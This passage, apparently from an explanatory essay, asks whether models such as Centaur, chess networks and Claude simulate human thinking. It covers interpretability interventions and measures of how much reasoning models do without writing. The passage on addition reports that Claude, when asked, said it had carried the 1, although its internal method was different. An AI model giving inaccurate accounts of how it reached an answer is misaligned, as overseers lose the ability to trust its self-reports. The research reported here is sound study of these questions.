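*Centaur: A model without a theory*, by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, argues more broadly that nobody had subjected Centaur to severe tests, that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, reports two of Bowers and colleagues' tests. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly recall about seven, and a prompt could get it to respond in one millisecond.

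The memory result is strong evidence that Centaur doesn't simulate human thinking on that task. The digits stay in Centaur's prompt, and its attention can copy them from there, so it can recall them without anything like human short-term memory. Psych-101 includes a digit-span task, yet training on people's answers evidently didn't give Centaur a general limit on how much it could remember. The result also contradicts the claim that Centaur can simulate people in any experiment that can be described in words.

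The reaction time is weaker evidence. Centaur produces text, so a response time is a number it writes, unrelated to how long its computation takes. The test still shows that Centaur will write response times no person could achieve, which matters if researchers want to use it in place of volunteers.

According to O'Grady, Bowers concludes that Centaur can't be trusted to generalise beyond its training data. Later results from Binz's group partly answer this concern. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces a larger collection, Psych-201, and finds that Centaur fits people better on new tasks. The improvement is small but probably real, averaging 0.28 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.10.

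Oh and Gobet's results suggest that how well a fine-tuned model does on unfamiliar experiments depends on its size. On familiar experiments, even a model with 0.6 billion weights could match Centaur if they added enough new weights in fine-tuning. On 18 experiments from Psych-201, larger models did clearly better, and only three of their fourteen fine-tuned models beat an ordinary 14-billion-weight model that had not been trained on Psych-101.

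Binz and colleagues had partly anticipated the complaint about explanation. They used Centaur to improve a theory of how people choose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model had generated the theory that people count the positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, where people went against the count and sided with a more reliable expert. The researchers therefore replaced the strict order with a weighted mixture of counting and trusting the better experts. The new rule fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did, and it was a formula that people could read. Oh and Gobet recommend using their own models in much the same way, and say these models are not theories of cognition because they don't specify a mechanism.

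### What a decisive test would vary

A better test would change the outcomes a person received but keep their choices the same. For example, two records of the reversal game could each show a player choosing the first machine ten times, with the last four choices winning in one record and losing in the other. A predictor that uses only the choices would give both players the same chance of switching, but people would usually switch more often after the losses. Both records would look like normal sessions, unlike the strangely worded masked prompts. Researchers could give people the same sequences of wins and losses and compare how much each extra loss changes people's choices with how much it changes Centaur's.

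A similar test is needed to see whether Centaur follows instructions when the prompt contains no earlier choices. Researchers could tell both people and Centaur to press J every time, or reverse the goal of a familiar game, and compare their first few choices before a record builds up. They could then let Centaur continue on its own to see whether it keeps following the instruction or returns to the usual pattern for that game.

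Even if Centaur matched people in all of this, it might still be reaching the same choices by a different process. To test for simulation, researchers would need a proposed intermediate state, such as the running value that Q-learning assigns to each machine. They could look for activity in Centaur that seems to encode the first machine's value, then replace it with activity from a record in which that machine is worth less. If Centaur uses the value as the theory proposes, its probability of switching machines should rise by a predictable amount, and the next reward should update the altered value instead of the original one. Binz and colleagues name studying Centaur's internal representations as a next step, and Oh and Gobet also leave the question of mechanism to such work.

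## Chess networks trained on human games

To test whether Centaur simulates people, researchers would need to propose an intermediate state to look for. Chess offers an obvious candidate, the positions that players often imagine while choosing a move. A player might think, "If I take the pawn, she takes back, and then nothing defends my rook." A chess program can compute the right continuation for comparison, and websites record huge numbers of games, along with the players' ratings and the time they spent on each move. Researchers can therefore ask whether a network that predicts people's moves has learned to look ahead as they do.

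### Predicting moves without search

Programs built to win at chess are poor models of the people who play it. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested Stockfish, a leading engine that searches through possible continuations, with its search limited to various depths. Stockfish chose the human player's move 33% to 41% of the time. The weakened versions still matched strong players better than weak ones, so limiting the search made Stockfish worse at chess without making it play like a beginner. Leela Chess Zero, an engine whose network learns by playing against itself, matched the human player's move at most 46% of the time.

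The researchers then trained a network of Leela's type on human games from the website Lichess and called it Maia. There are nine Maia models, one for each 100-point band of ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each was trained on 12 million games. The average Lichess rating is about 1525, and a tenth of players are above 2000. Maia takes as input the current position and the last six moves by each side, then gives the most likely next move in a single forward pass, with no search.

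The peak scores the paper reports for Maia models range from 50.8% to 52.9% of human moves matched, leaving out openings and moves made in a rush. Each model did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. Maia also predicted people's blunders better than Leela did, so its advantage didn't come from finding good moves.

Adding a small search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Later work showed that this result depended on how the search was set up, so it doesn't show that explicit look-ahead is useless for modeling human players.

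### Search held close to human play

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts from the problem that models trained only to imitate people may not match their playing strength. The weakest Maia models can play better than the people they learned from, because choosing the most likely move averages out individual mistakes. The strongest Maia model, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, falls hundreds of rating points short of them, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan.

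Their remedy was a search that stays close to what people would play. Let *τ*(*a*) be the probability that the imitation network gives to move *a*, and let *Q*(*a*) be the search's estimate of the result after that move, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. The method looks for new probabilities *π*(*a*) that maximise

Σ *π*(*a*)*Q*(*a*) − *λ* Σ *π*(*a*) log[*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*)].

The first sum is the expected result. The second, called the KL divergence, is zero when *π* equals *τ* and grows as *π* shifts towards moves that people rarely choose. The number *λ* sets how strongly departures from human play are penalised. In the solution, *π*(*a*) is proportional to *τ*(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*), which weights each move's human probability by how well the move turns out.

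Suppose the network gives an obvious recapture a probability of 80% and a quieter move 20%, and the search values them at 0 and 0.4. The odds of the quiet move start at 1 to 4, and the formula multiplies them by exp(0.4/*λ*). The quiet move's probability rises to only 22% if *λ* is 4, but to 65% if *λ* is 0.2 and 93% if *λ* is 0.1. When *λ* is 0.2, the 65% mixture has an expected result of 0.26 and a penalty of 0.095, so it scores about 0.165. Keeping the human probabilities would score 0.08. Always playing the quiet move would score about the same, since the penalty would offset most of its expected result of 0.4.

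Jacob and colleagues used this exact form in the board game Diplomacy. In chess, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which follows one promising line at a time, evaluates the new position it reaches and updates its estimates for the moves along the way. This search approximates a version of the formula that measures the distance in the opposite direction, but they didn't find the exact form critical. The table shows the results with 50 lines per move. A higher weight keeps the search closer to human play. The last column counts a draw as half a win.

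| Weight on human play | Maia 1100 predicting 1100s | Maia 1900 predicting 1900s | Maia 1900's score against itself without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 53.2% | – |
| 10 | 51.2% | 53.6% | 72% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 54.0% | 80% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 54.3% | 88% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 53.8% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 52.4% | 94% |

Search made Maia 1900 much stronger and, within a range of settings, slightly better at predicting human moves. When the search gave too little weight to human play, Maia kept getting stronger but predicted worse. This explains the conflict with the earlier finding by McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, who used a standard engine's settings.

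### What the gain from search could mean

The natural interpretation is that strong players plan, that Maia hadn't fully learned to predict the results of their planning, and that search made up some of the difference. Consistent with this, search helped predict 1900-rated players more than 1100-rated ones. It also tended to help more in slower games. For 1900-rated players, the gain rose from 0.8 points in three-minute games to 2.2 points (uncertain by about half a point) in games with fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds a move.

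Search can improve a prediction only where the network's estimate of how often people play a move is wrong. In the two-move example with *λ* at 0.2, raising the quiet move from 20% to 65% lowers the average penalty only if people play it more than about 41% of the time in such positions. If they play it 20% of the time, as the network predicted, the change makes the prediction worse. Maia 1900's penalty fell from 1.440 to 1.418 with search, so the network must have been underestimating how often people play some moves whose merits a short search reveals.

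Even if adding search improves predictions of strong players' moves, that doesn't establish that the players found those moves by searching. Strong players with plenty of time make better moves, however they find them, and search shifts the predictions towards better moves. It would help just as much in predicting a grandmaster who recognised the right move at a glance. Search also runs the network on many positions instead of one, which can correct some of the network's errors even if the player does nothing similar. It's also possible that Maia was too limited and that a better network would need no search. There would be stronger evidence that players search if a search of a particular depth predicted their mistakes because it failed to reach the same distant replies that they missed.

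In Diplomacy, the method raised the average score by a factor of 1.4 but predicted people's moves about as well as imitation alone. Search can therefore make a model play much better without improving its predictions of what people will do.

### Learning how long people think

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess model trained on how long people took over their moves as well as which moves they played. Allie treats a game as a language model treats a text, with moves in place of words and the players' ratings at the start. Its training set contained 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for all their moves. At every turn, Allie predicts the next move, how many seconds the person will spend on it and the result of the game.

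Allie's predicted times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones, so they accounted for about half of the variation. The predictions tended to be too low, probably because most blitz moves take under five seconds and a low prediction is more likely to be close.

Sternberg used people's response times as evidence about their mental steps. Allie's predicted times are much weaker evidence about its own steps, because its training data included people's actual response times. Allie has learned which positions make people stop and think, but it could predict this by recognising the kind of position, without reproducing people's thinking.

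Zhang and colleagues then used the predicted times to set how many lines a search explores. The number is *c* × *t*, rounded down, where *t* is the predicted time in seconds and *c* is a constant chosen so that the average is 50 lines. If the average predicted time were five seconds, *c* would be 10, and the search would explore 10 lines for a recapture predicted to take one second and 200 for a decision predicted to take twenty.

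This search hardly changed how well Allie predicted moves. Accuracy was 55.7% without it and 55.9% with it, and the benefit appeared among players rated 2300 and above. A search that explored 50 lines on every move also scored 55.9%, so matching the amount of search to human effort made no visible difference to prediction.

Search made a large difference to Allie's strength. Zhang and colleagues had Allie play people online and compared its level of play with that of its opponents, which it was supposed to match. The average gap was 127 rating points without search, 80 with the constant search and 49 with the search that followed human thinking time. Against players rated about 2500, roughly grandmaster level, the three versions performed at 2136, 2318 and 2528. The version without search played far below these opponents, even though it had been trained on such players' games and was given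 its opponent's rating. A single blunder can lose a game, so a model can predict most of an expert's moves and still not play at the expert's level (a later section covers how errors build up).

Some opponents complained that Allie blundered late in the game and sometimes took a long time when only one move was reasonable. The second complaint concerns thinking time, which Allie was specifically trained to imitate. However, these players knew they were facing a program, which may have influenced their impressions.

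### Better predictions from better networks

Newer networks are more accurate than both Maia and Allie, and they don't use search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3, a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adjusts its attention to the geometry of the position. They tested it on the 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had used for Allie.

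| Model | Weights | Search | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the model closest to the player's rating | 92 million | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | no | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | no | 55.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | no | 57.1% |

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine Maia models with one that takes the players' ratings as input, and it was particularly good at giving more probability to the errors people actually made. For context, the table includes GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, which beat both of them though it wasn't designed for chess.

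Maia-3's accuracy weakens the case that predicting people well requires explicit search. Its lead over earlier models grew with the players' ratings, and search had helped most with strong players. The larger gains there may mean that Maia-3 does some of the looking ahead within its forward pass, but it could equally be better at recognising good moves without looking ahead. Adding search to Maia-3 might still improve its predictions of experts, and the accuracy figures don't change the finding that search brings an imitator's playing strength closer to that of experts.

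Some of the improvement comes from knowing the game's recent history rather than from calculation. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3's design predicted people substantially better when it could also see the previous seven positions, even though the best move depends almost entirely on the current one. People form plans and stick with them, and their recent moves reveal those plans. *Otter* (2026) also uses the clock, since people blunder more and prefer forcing moves when they are short of time. It claims state-of-the-art accuracy with only 15.3 million weights, but its introduction presents it as an advance on Maia-2, which Maia-3 had already beaten by five points. The claim is therefore not a good reason to rank Otter above Maia-3.

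All these models describe a typical player of a given rating. Chess is also well suited to modeling individual players. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a player could be identified from a few games and that fine-tuning a model on one person's games improved predictions. More recent methods need only a few games per player because they start from prototype players.

### The board and the player inside the network

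*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) studies a language model trained on written records of real games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The model was trained only to predict the next character, and nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. According to Karvonen's blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, a version with 50 million weights, trained on 5 million games, reached a rating of about 1300.

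Probes could read the positions of the pieces and the players' skill from the model's internal activity. Karvonen then edited the board represented inside the model to check whether the model used it. If an edit removes a knight, for instance, a model that relies on its internal board should stop proposing moves for that knight. He also found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to skill, and adding it raised the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times.

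The board is an intermediate state in a clear sense, but it is a state of the game, and a player who can see the board doesn't have to reconstruct it from a list of moves. Anything that predicted legal moves from such a list would have to keep track of the pieces somehow. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm for how the model does this.

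The skill estimate is further from human thinking. A player rated 1300 doesn't work out her rating before choosing a move, but the model has to predict the moves of whoever is playing. The change in win rate also suggests that the model didn't use all of its ability when it predicted ordinary players. A good imitator of weak players should do this, but it means that the model isn't limited in the way the players are.

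### Look-ahead in a network trained by self-play

The best evidence that a network can look ahead without an explicit search comes from Leela, which learned by playing against itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off Leela's search and studied its network alone. They used difficult puzzles that the network could solve in one pass. Each solution begins with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

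A probe could predict that third move with 92% accuracy. To test causation, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied the activity at one square into the run on the original position. This had little effect for most squares, but for certain squares, including some where future moves would land, it drastically changed the network's choice of move. They also found an attention head that carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first, and disabling it in a targeted way hurt the network's performance unusually badly. The network therefore represented a future move and used it to choose the present one, much as language models can choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it.

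Jenner and colleagues acknowledged that they followed only one line of play per position, chose unusually complex positions and couldn't describe the algorithm exactly. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, although this varies a lot with the position. These findings replace the earlier picture of a single short line. They also bear on whether the network performs anything like a search, which the forum post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* had disputed.

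The second study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), repeated Jenner's tests on "forgotten" puzzles, whose solutions seem to emerge in the network's earlier layers and then are replaced by another move. It concluded that look-ahead works in these cases but learned priors override it. A wrong answer from a network is therefore weak evidence that it didn't look ahead.

None of this shows that a network trained on human games looks ahead. Leela's training rewards it for finding the moves that a search would choose, including deep tactics, whereas training a network to imitate 1500-rated players penalizes it for finding tactics that those players miss.

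Leela also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search. During training, a search typically evaluates hundreds of positions before each move, and the network learns to predict the move the search will choose. It has to do this in one pass, which leaves no room to visit those positions one by one. Researchers have found that the network represents a few important future moves, but they haven't shown that it goes through the steps of the search that produced its training data. So imitating a process that looks ahead can teach a network to look ahead, though probably by a different method.

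There is still little evidence of the same kind about networks that imitate human players. Monroe and colleagues found thousands of features in Maia-3's activity, and many of those they examined correspond to patterns that players know, such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others at once. They describe this work as preliminary and leave the question of planning to deeper analysis. A fork feature could be part of a calculation or could simply register a familiar pattern.

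Maia-3 would be a good subject for Jenner's tests because it takes the player's rating as an input. Researchers could keep the position fixed and raise the rating from 1100 to 2300. If Maia-3 simulates how players at each level think, activity on the squares of future moves should matter more as the rating rises, and at the lower rating the look-ahead should fail on continuations that weaker players miss. If the look-ahead is just as deep at both ratings and only the final choice changes, Maia-3 would be more like a strong player who knows what mistakes weaker players make.

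## What language models compute before they write anything

Researchers have already studied large language models using causal interventions like those suggested for Maia-3. These models handle a much wider range of problems than chess. A model can't write anything down during a single forward pass, so any steps toward an answer must appear in its internal activity.

### Drawing an attribution graph

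Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024. Each artificial neuron tends to serve many unrelated functions, so examining neurons one at a time reveals little. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that approximates what Claude's neurons do, using 30 million *features*. A feature is a unit that is active only occasionally and often stands for something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. People label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

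For a given prompt, the researchers can then draw an attribution graph. Its points are the active features, and its arrows show how much each feature raised or lowered the activity of others. They remove the parts that contribute little and group similar features by hand. The pruned graph is a hypothesis about how the model got from the prompt to the answer, and it leaves out a lot. The replacement model doesn't match Claude's activity exactly, and nobody can interpret the difference. The method also copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining what produced them.

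Lindsey and colleagues checked their graphs by suppressing, boosting or swapping groups of features in Claude itself. They gave most weight to the effects on Claude's final answer, because their way of intervening guaranteed some of the predicted effects on other features. The graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The examples therefore show that Claude can work in the ways described, but not how often it does. Claude had also received other training in addition to imitation.

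### A rhyme, a capital and a sum

The most human-like case is a rhyming couplet. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". Changing the features at any other point in the text had no effect. The researchers also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the next line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

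People who write couplets often pick the rhyme first too, though nobody compared Claude's procedure with a poet's. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether Claude wrote the others without planning or the method failed to detect the plan.

The evidence is more mixed for prompts that require chaining two facts. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would probably think of Texas and then of Austin. In Claude, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Claude used the state as an intermediate step. But they also found a shortcut alongside the two steps, presumably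 a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

Claude added 36 and 59 differently from the way people learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. It used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used a memorised table to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results determine the answer, because 95 is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

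Many people also memorise the table of single digits, but Claude makes a rough estimate instead of carrying. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had carried the 1. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this mismatch as an example of an explanation that leaves out how the model actually reached its answer. Some people do estimate when they add in their heads, so Claude's method may be less alien than it looks next to the one taught in school, but the experiment did not match it to any particular human method.

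Claude used the same digit table to predict the year of publication in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Whoever wrote the citation presumably copied the year from the article, so Claude reproduced the text by a calculation that the writer never made. Yudkowsky expected prediction to require this kind of extra work.

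### Difficulty across the layers

How long people take to respond also reveals something about their thinking. Centaur's uncertainty predicted these response times, but any model with the same output would have predicted them equally well. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) asked whether a model's earlier layers contain information, absent from its output, about how hard people find a task.

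The researchers tested 18 language models and two vision models. The language models ranged from 124 million to 405 billion weights and were trained only to predict text. Most of the tasks include questions with a tempting wrong answer.

| Task | Tempting wrong answer | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling capitals | Chicago, as the capital of Illinois | Accuracy, response time and typing by 56 people |
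| Choosing between two cities | The same | Accuracy and response time of 41 people |
| Classifying animals | A whale as a fish | Accuracy, response time and mouse movements of 108 people |
| Inferring someone's gender | "Man" for a carpenter who is a grandmother | None |
| Judging logical arguments | "Invalid" for a valid argument with an implausible conclusion | Accuracy and response time |
| Recognising distorted pictures | None specified | Accuracy and response time |

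Hu and colleagues followed a model's progress with the logit lens, which converts the activity at each layer into probabilities for the next word as if that layer were the last. Suppose the log odds of Springfield over Chicago at five successive layers are −0.5, −2, −1, 1 and 3. Chicago is more probable at first, and Springfield is more probable from the fourth layer on. They would record a decision time of 4 and a change of mind of 2, the size of the log odds when Chicago was furthest ahead.

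Models generally settled on an answer later when there was a tempting wrong one. In these cases they also switched answers more on the questions about capitals and animals, but not on those about gender or logic. The clearest reversals came from medium-sized models. On the capitals, a model with 13 billion weights tended to favour the big city first and then the right answer. The smallest model favoured the big city throughout, and the largest favoured the right answer throughout. If reversals are a sign of human-like processing, a model can stop showing that sign because it has become better at the task.

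The researchers then predicted each human measure from four properties of the model's output, such as its uncertainty and its confidence in the right answer. When they added, one at a time, measures of how the computation developed across the layers, the prediction improved in many cases. So the layers contain some information about human difficulty beyond what the output shows.

Some measures accounted for a substantial share of the variation in human behaviour, but many accounted for almost none. Hu and colleagues counted a measure as an improvement if its Bayes factor was above 1, meaning that the human data were more probable with the measure added than without it. Some of the improvements could therefore be very small. Larger models predicted people better on the logic questions and worse on the animals, but there were only 19 animals, so that result could easily be due to chance.

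Even a high correlation wouldn't show that the model and the people shared a process. A longer list takes the clerk more time, and it takes a network that uses the pairwise method more rounds of combining. The network's progress would therefore predict the clerk's time, even though the network never computes his balances. Similarly, Chicago is much more famous than Springfield, which could make the question about Illinois hard for anything that learned from ordinary text, whatever its method.

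Hu and colleagues compare summary measures of human thinking and a model's forward pass, not individual moments in them, and say that similar properties of a question may help or hinder both. They also ask whether a forward pass is more like one person's thinking or an average over many people. If half the participants immediately thought of Springfield and half of Chicago, the averages would suggest conflict even if no individual had felt any.

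### Words the model has in mind

A later Anthropic study makes a broader comparison with human thought. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for ideas that a model could put into words but hadn't. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a new method, the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text or a later one, and averages this over a thousand texts:

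*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ].

Here *h*ₗ is the activity at layer *l*, *h*_final is the activity at the last layer, and E stands for the average. Multiplying a layer's activity by *J*ₗ and converting the result into words gives a ranked list of what that activity tends to make the model say across many contexts. "J-space" is the researchers' name for the part of the activity that a few such word patterns can account for.

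For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate fact, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

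Swapping the intermediate fact took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, as we would expect if the model worked out the animal first. This is evidence against the possibility that the pattern for "spider" already contains a trace of "8". The experiment also supports the Dallas result with a different method and many more examples.

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a model's activity, but it had most of the influence on this kind of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues used another method to find each intermediate fact in the model's activity, then split what they found into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part redirected the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, and swapping the much larger outside part redirected it on 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they stopped the outside part from influencing the J-space.

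Other abilities didn't depend on the J-space. In one test, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. People can likewise speak a language without thinking about which one it is.

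### How closely the workspace resembles ours

The comparison with people comes from global workspace theory, an influential account of conscious thought. In this theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's processing without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, where many other systems can use it. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space plays a similar role, because the model can report its contents, hold them during another task, reason with them and use them for many purposes. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

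Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's report changed while they were writing their commentary on it, partly in response to their questions. They helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, so they were well placed to question the comparison, but their involvement does not replace an independent replication.

The theory predicts that an ambiguous stimulus enters the brain's workspace as one interpretation or the other, in a sudden all-or-nothing change. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave the model blends of two country names in sentences about, for example, a place someone had always wanted to visit. In the early layers, the activity followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it settled near one country or the other and switched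 sharply between them as the proportions changed. This measurement didn't use the Jacobian lens, so the lens can't have created the effect. But we would also expect a sharp switch in any system that has to sort its input into categories.

When the researchers removed the strongest J-space patterns from a wide band of layers, the model's accuracy on questions that required working out an intermediate fact dropped almost to zero, and it got much worse at analogies, translation and writing sonnets. It could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before. Anthropic's summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" is too sweeping, because Claude could still answer exam questions that most people would have to think about. The researchers acknowledge that what is automatic for the model only partly matches what is automatic for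 a person.

The limits on what the J-space can hold are also less like those of human memory than they look. As the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any time, which is close to the number of items people can usually keep in mind. But that count includes words found at any layer, and a single layer held only one or two. When the list had a theme, such as animals, nearly all of its 80 words appeared in the J-space after the model had read only the first few, so the J-space seems to have been representing the theme. The model can also use attention to retrieve a word that has dropped out of the J-space, because the word is still in the prompt, whereas a person can't go back to a word they heard and forgot.

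Some of the J-space's contents differ from what we would find in a typical person. When the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the J-space contained the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. Replacing the English words with "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer to the Chinese word for "long". A native Chinese speaker would presumably not need English to answer.

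Gurnee and colleagues built the lens to look for patterns that lead to single words, so it was also bound to find word-like contents. They acknowledge that it misses many ideas that take several words to express. The experiments show that these patterns affect the model's reasoning, which the lens's design did not guarantee, but they don't show that the model got this arrangement from people. As the paper points out, a common format in which one process can leave a result for many others is useful in itself, so training could produce one even if the minds that wrote the text had none.

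### How far a model gets without writing

A model can clearly take a few steps within a pass. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt measured how well models do this on harder problems. He tested them on 907 fairly easy competition problems, requiring an immediate answer with no written reasoning, and on generated arithmetic with five to seven operations. In some runs, he repeated the problem several times before the model had to answer.

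| Model | Competition problems, stated once | Stated five times | Arithmetic, stated once | Stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 46.2% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 42.9% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1% | 39.4% | 34.7% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 22.4% | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 9.7% | 10.1% | 6.1% | 6.2% |

With repeats, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the competition problems that would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes. In one of them, it correctly counted the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next has three, which gives 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 ways. It failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, although a patient person could list all eight.

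The times are Opus 4.5's own estimates, not measurements of people. Greenblatt thinks most of the problems probably appear somewhere in the training data, though usually without the answer beside them. He found that the model did worse on problems with a higher estimated difficulty, which we would not expect if it had simply memorised the answers. It might still recognise a familiar type of problem. For example, 105 is well known as the number of ways to split eight things into pairs. When Opus 4.5 could reason in writing, it solved 90.6% of the competition problems.

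Text unrelated to the problem helped Opus 4.5 as much as repeats did. Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised its score on the competition problems to 51.0%, and a passage of dummy Latin text had the same effect. The filler contains no information about the problem, so the model must have used the extra positions to do more computation. But filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%, while repeats raised it to 68.3%.

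Questions that chain facts together are a cleaner test of whether a model can take one step after another, if it can't guess the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" just because her name and the country often appear together. They therefore left out questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in training.

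*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests models on questions that link less closely related facts, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that he died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such questions correctly with two linked facts and 34% with three. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and did better than the newer Opus 4.5. Accuracy in these models fell quickly with each added step, though newer models may handle more steps.

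Models have more trouble combining facts they learned recently. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which models, including GPT-4o, were fine-tuned on invented facts so that they couldn't rely on memorised answers or shortcuts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. A person who had learned both invented facts well could usually combine them.

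### Why the number of layers sets a limit

A forward pass is like a grid with a column for each token in the prompt and a row for each layer. A step that depends on an earlier step's result has to happen in a higher row, even when attention carries that result to a later column. Filler tokens add columns but no rows, so the model can do more work in parallel but can't carry out a longer chain of dependent steps.

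Gurnee and colleagues observed one such chain when Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single pass. The first result, 21, became the top word in the J-space about 71% of the way through the layers. The second, 42, followed about 8% further on, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. The researchers confirmed with further interventions that the model used these results at those depths. A person would reach the same three numbers in the same order, so this is good evidence of human-like steps on a short problem. For a longer calculation, the model would have to start earlier, fit the steps closer together or use another method.

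A network can often use another method, and some methods, such as the pairwise one for the clerk's lists, can handle a long sequence in a few rounds. The number of layers therefore doesn't translate directly into a maximum number of human steps. Chained facts are harder to compress because the model can't look up element 86 until it has found the number 86, unless it has already memorised the combined fact. The second fact also has to be available in a later layer than the first. Models may have failed with two invented facts because fine-tuning stored both in the same layers.

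Someone who spends three minutes on a problem can also notice a mistake and go back. A model can't send a result from a late layer back to an earlier one unless it writes the result down. Removing the J-space patterns did much less harm to Claude's answers to math word problems when it could write out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this to mean that the written steps contained intermediate results that Claude would otherwise have had to keep in its internal activity.

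## Written reasoning compared with human deliberation

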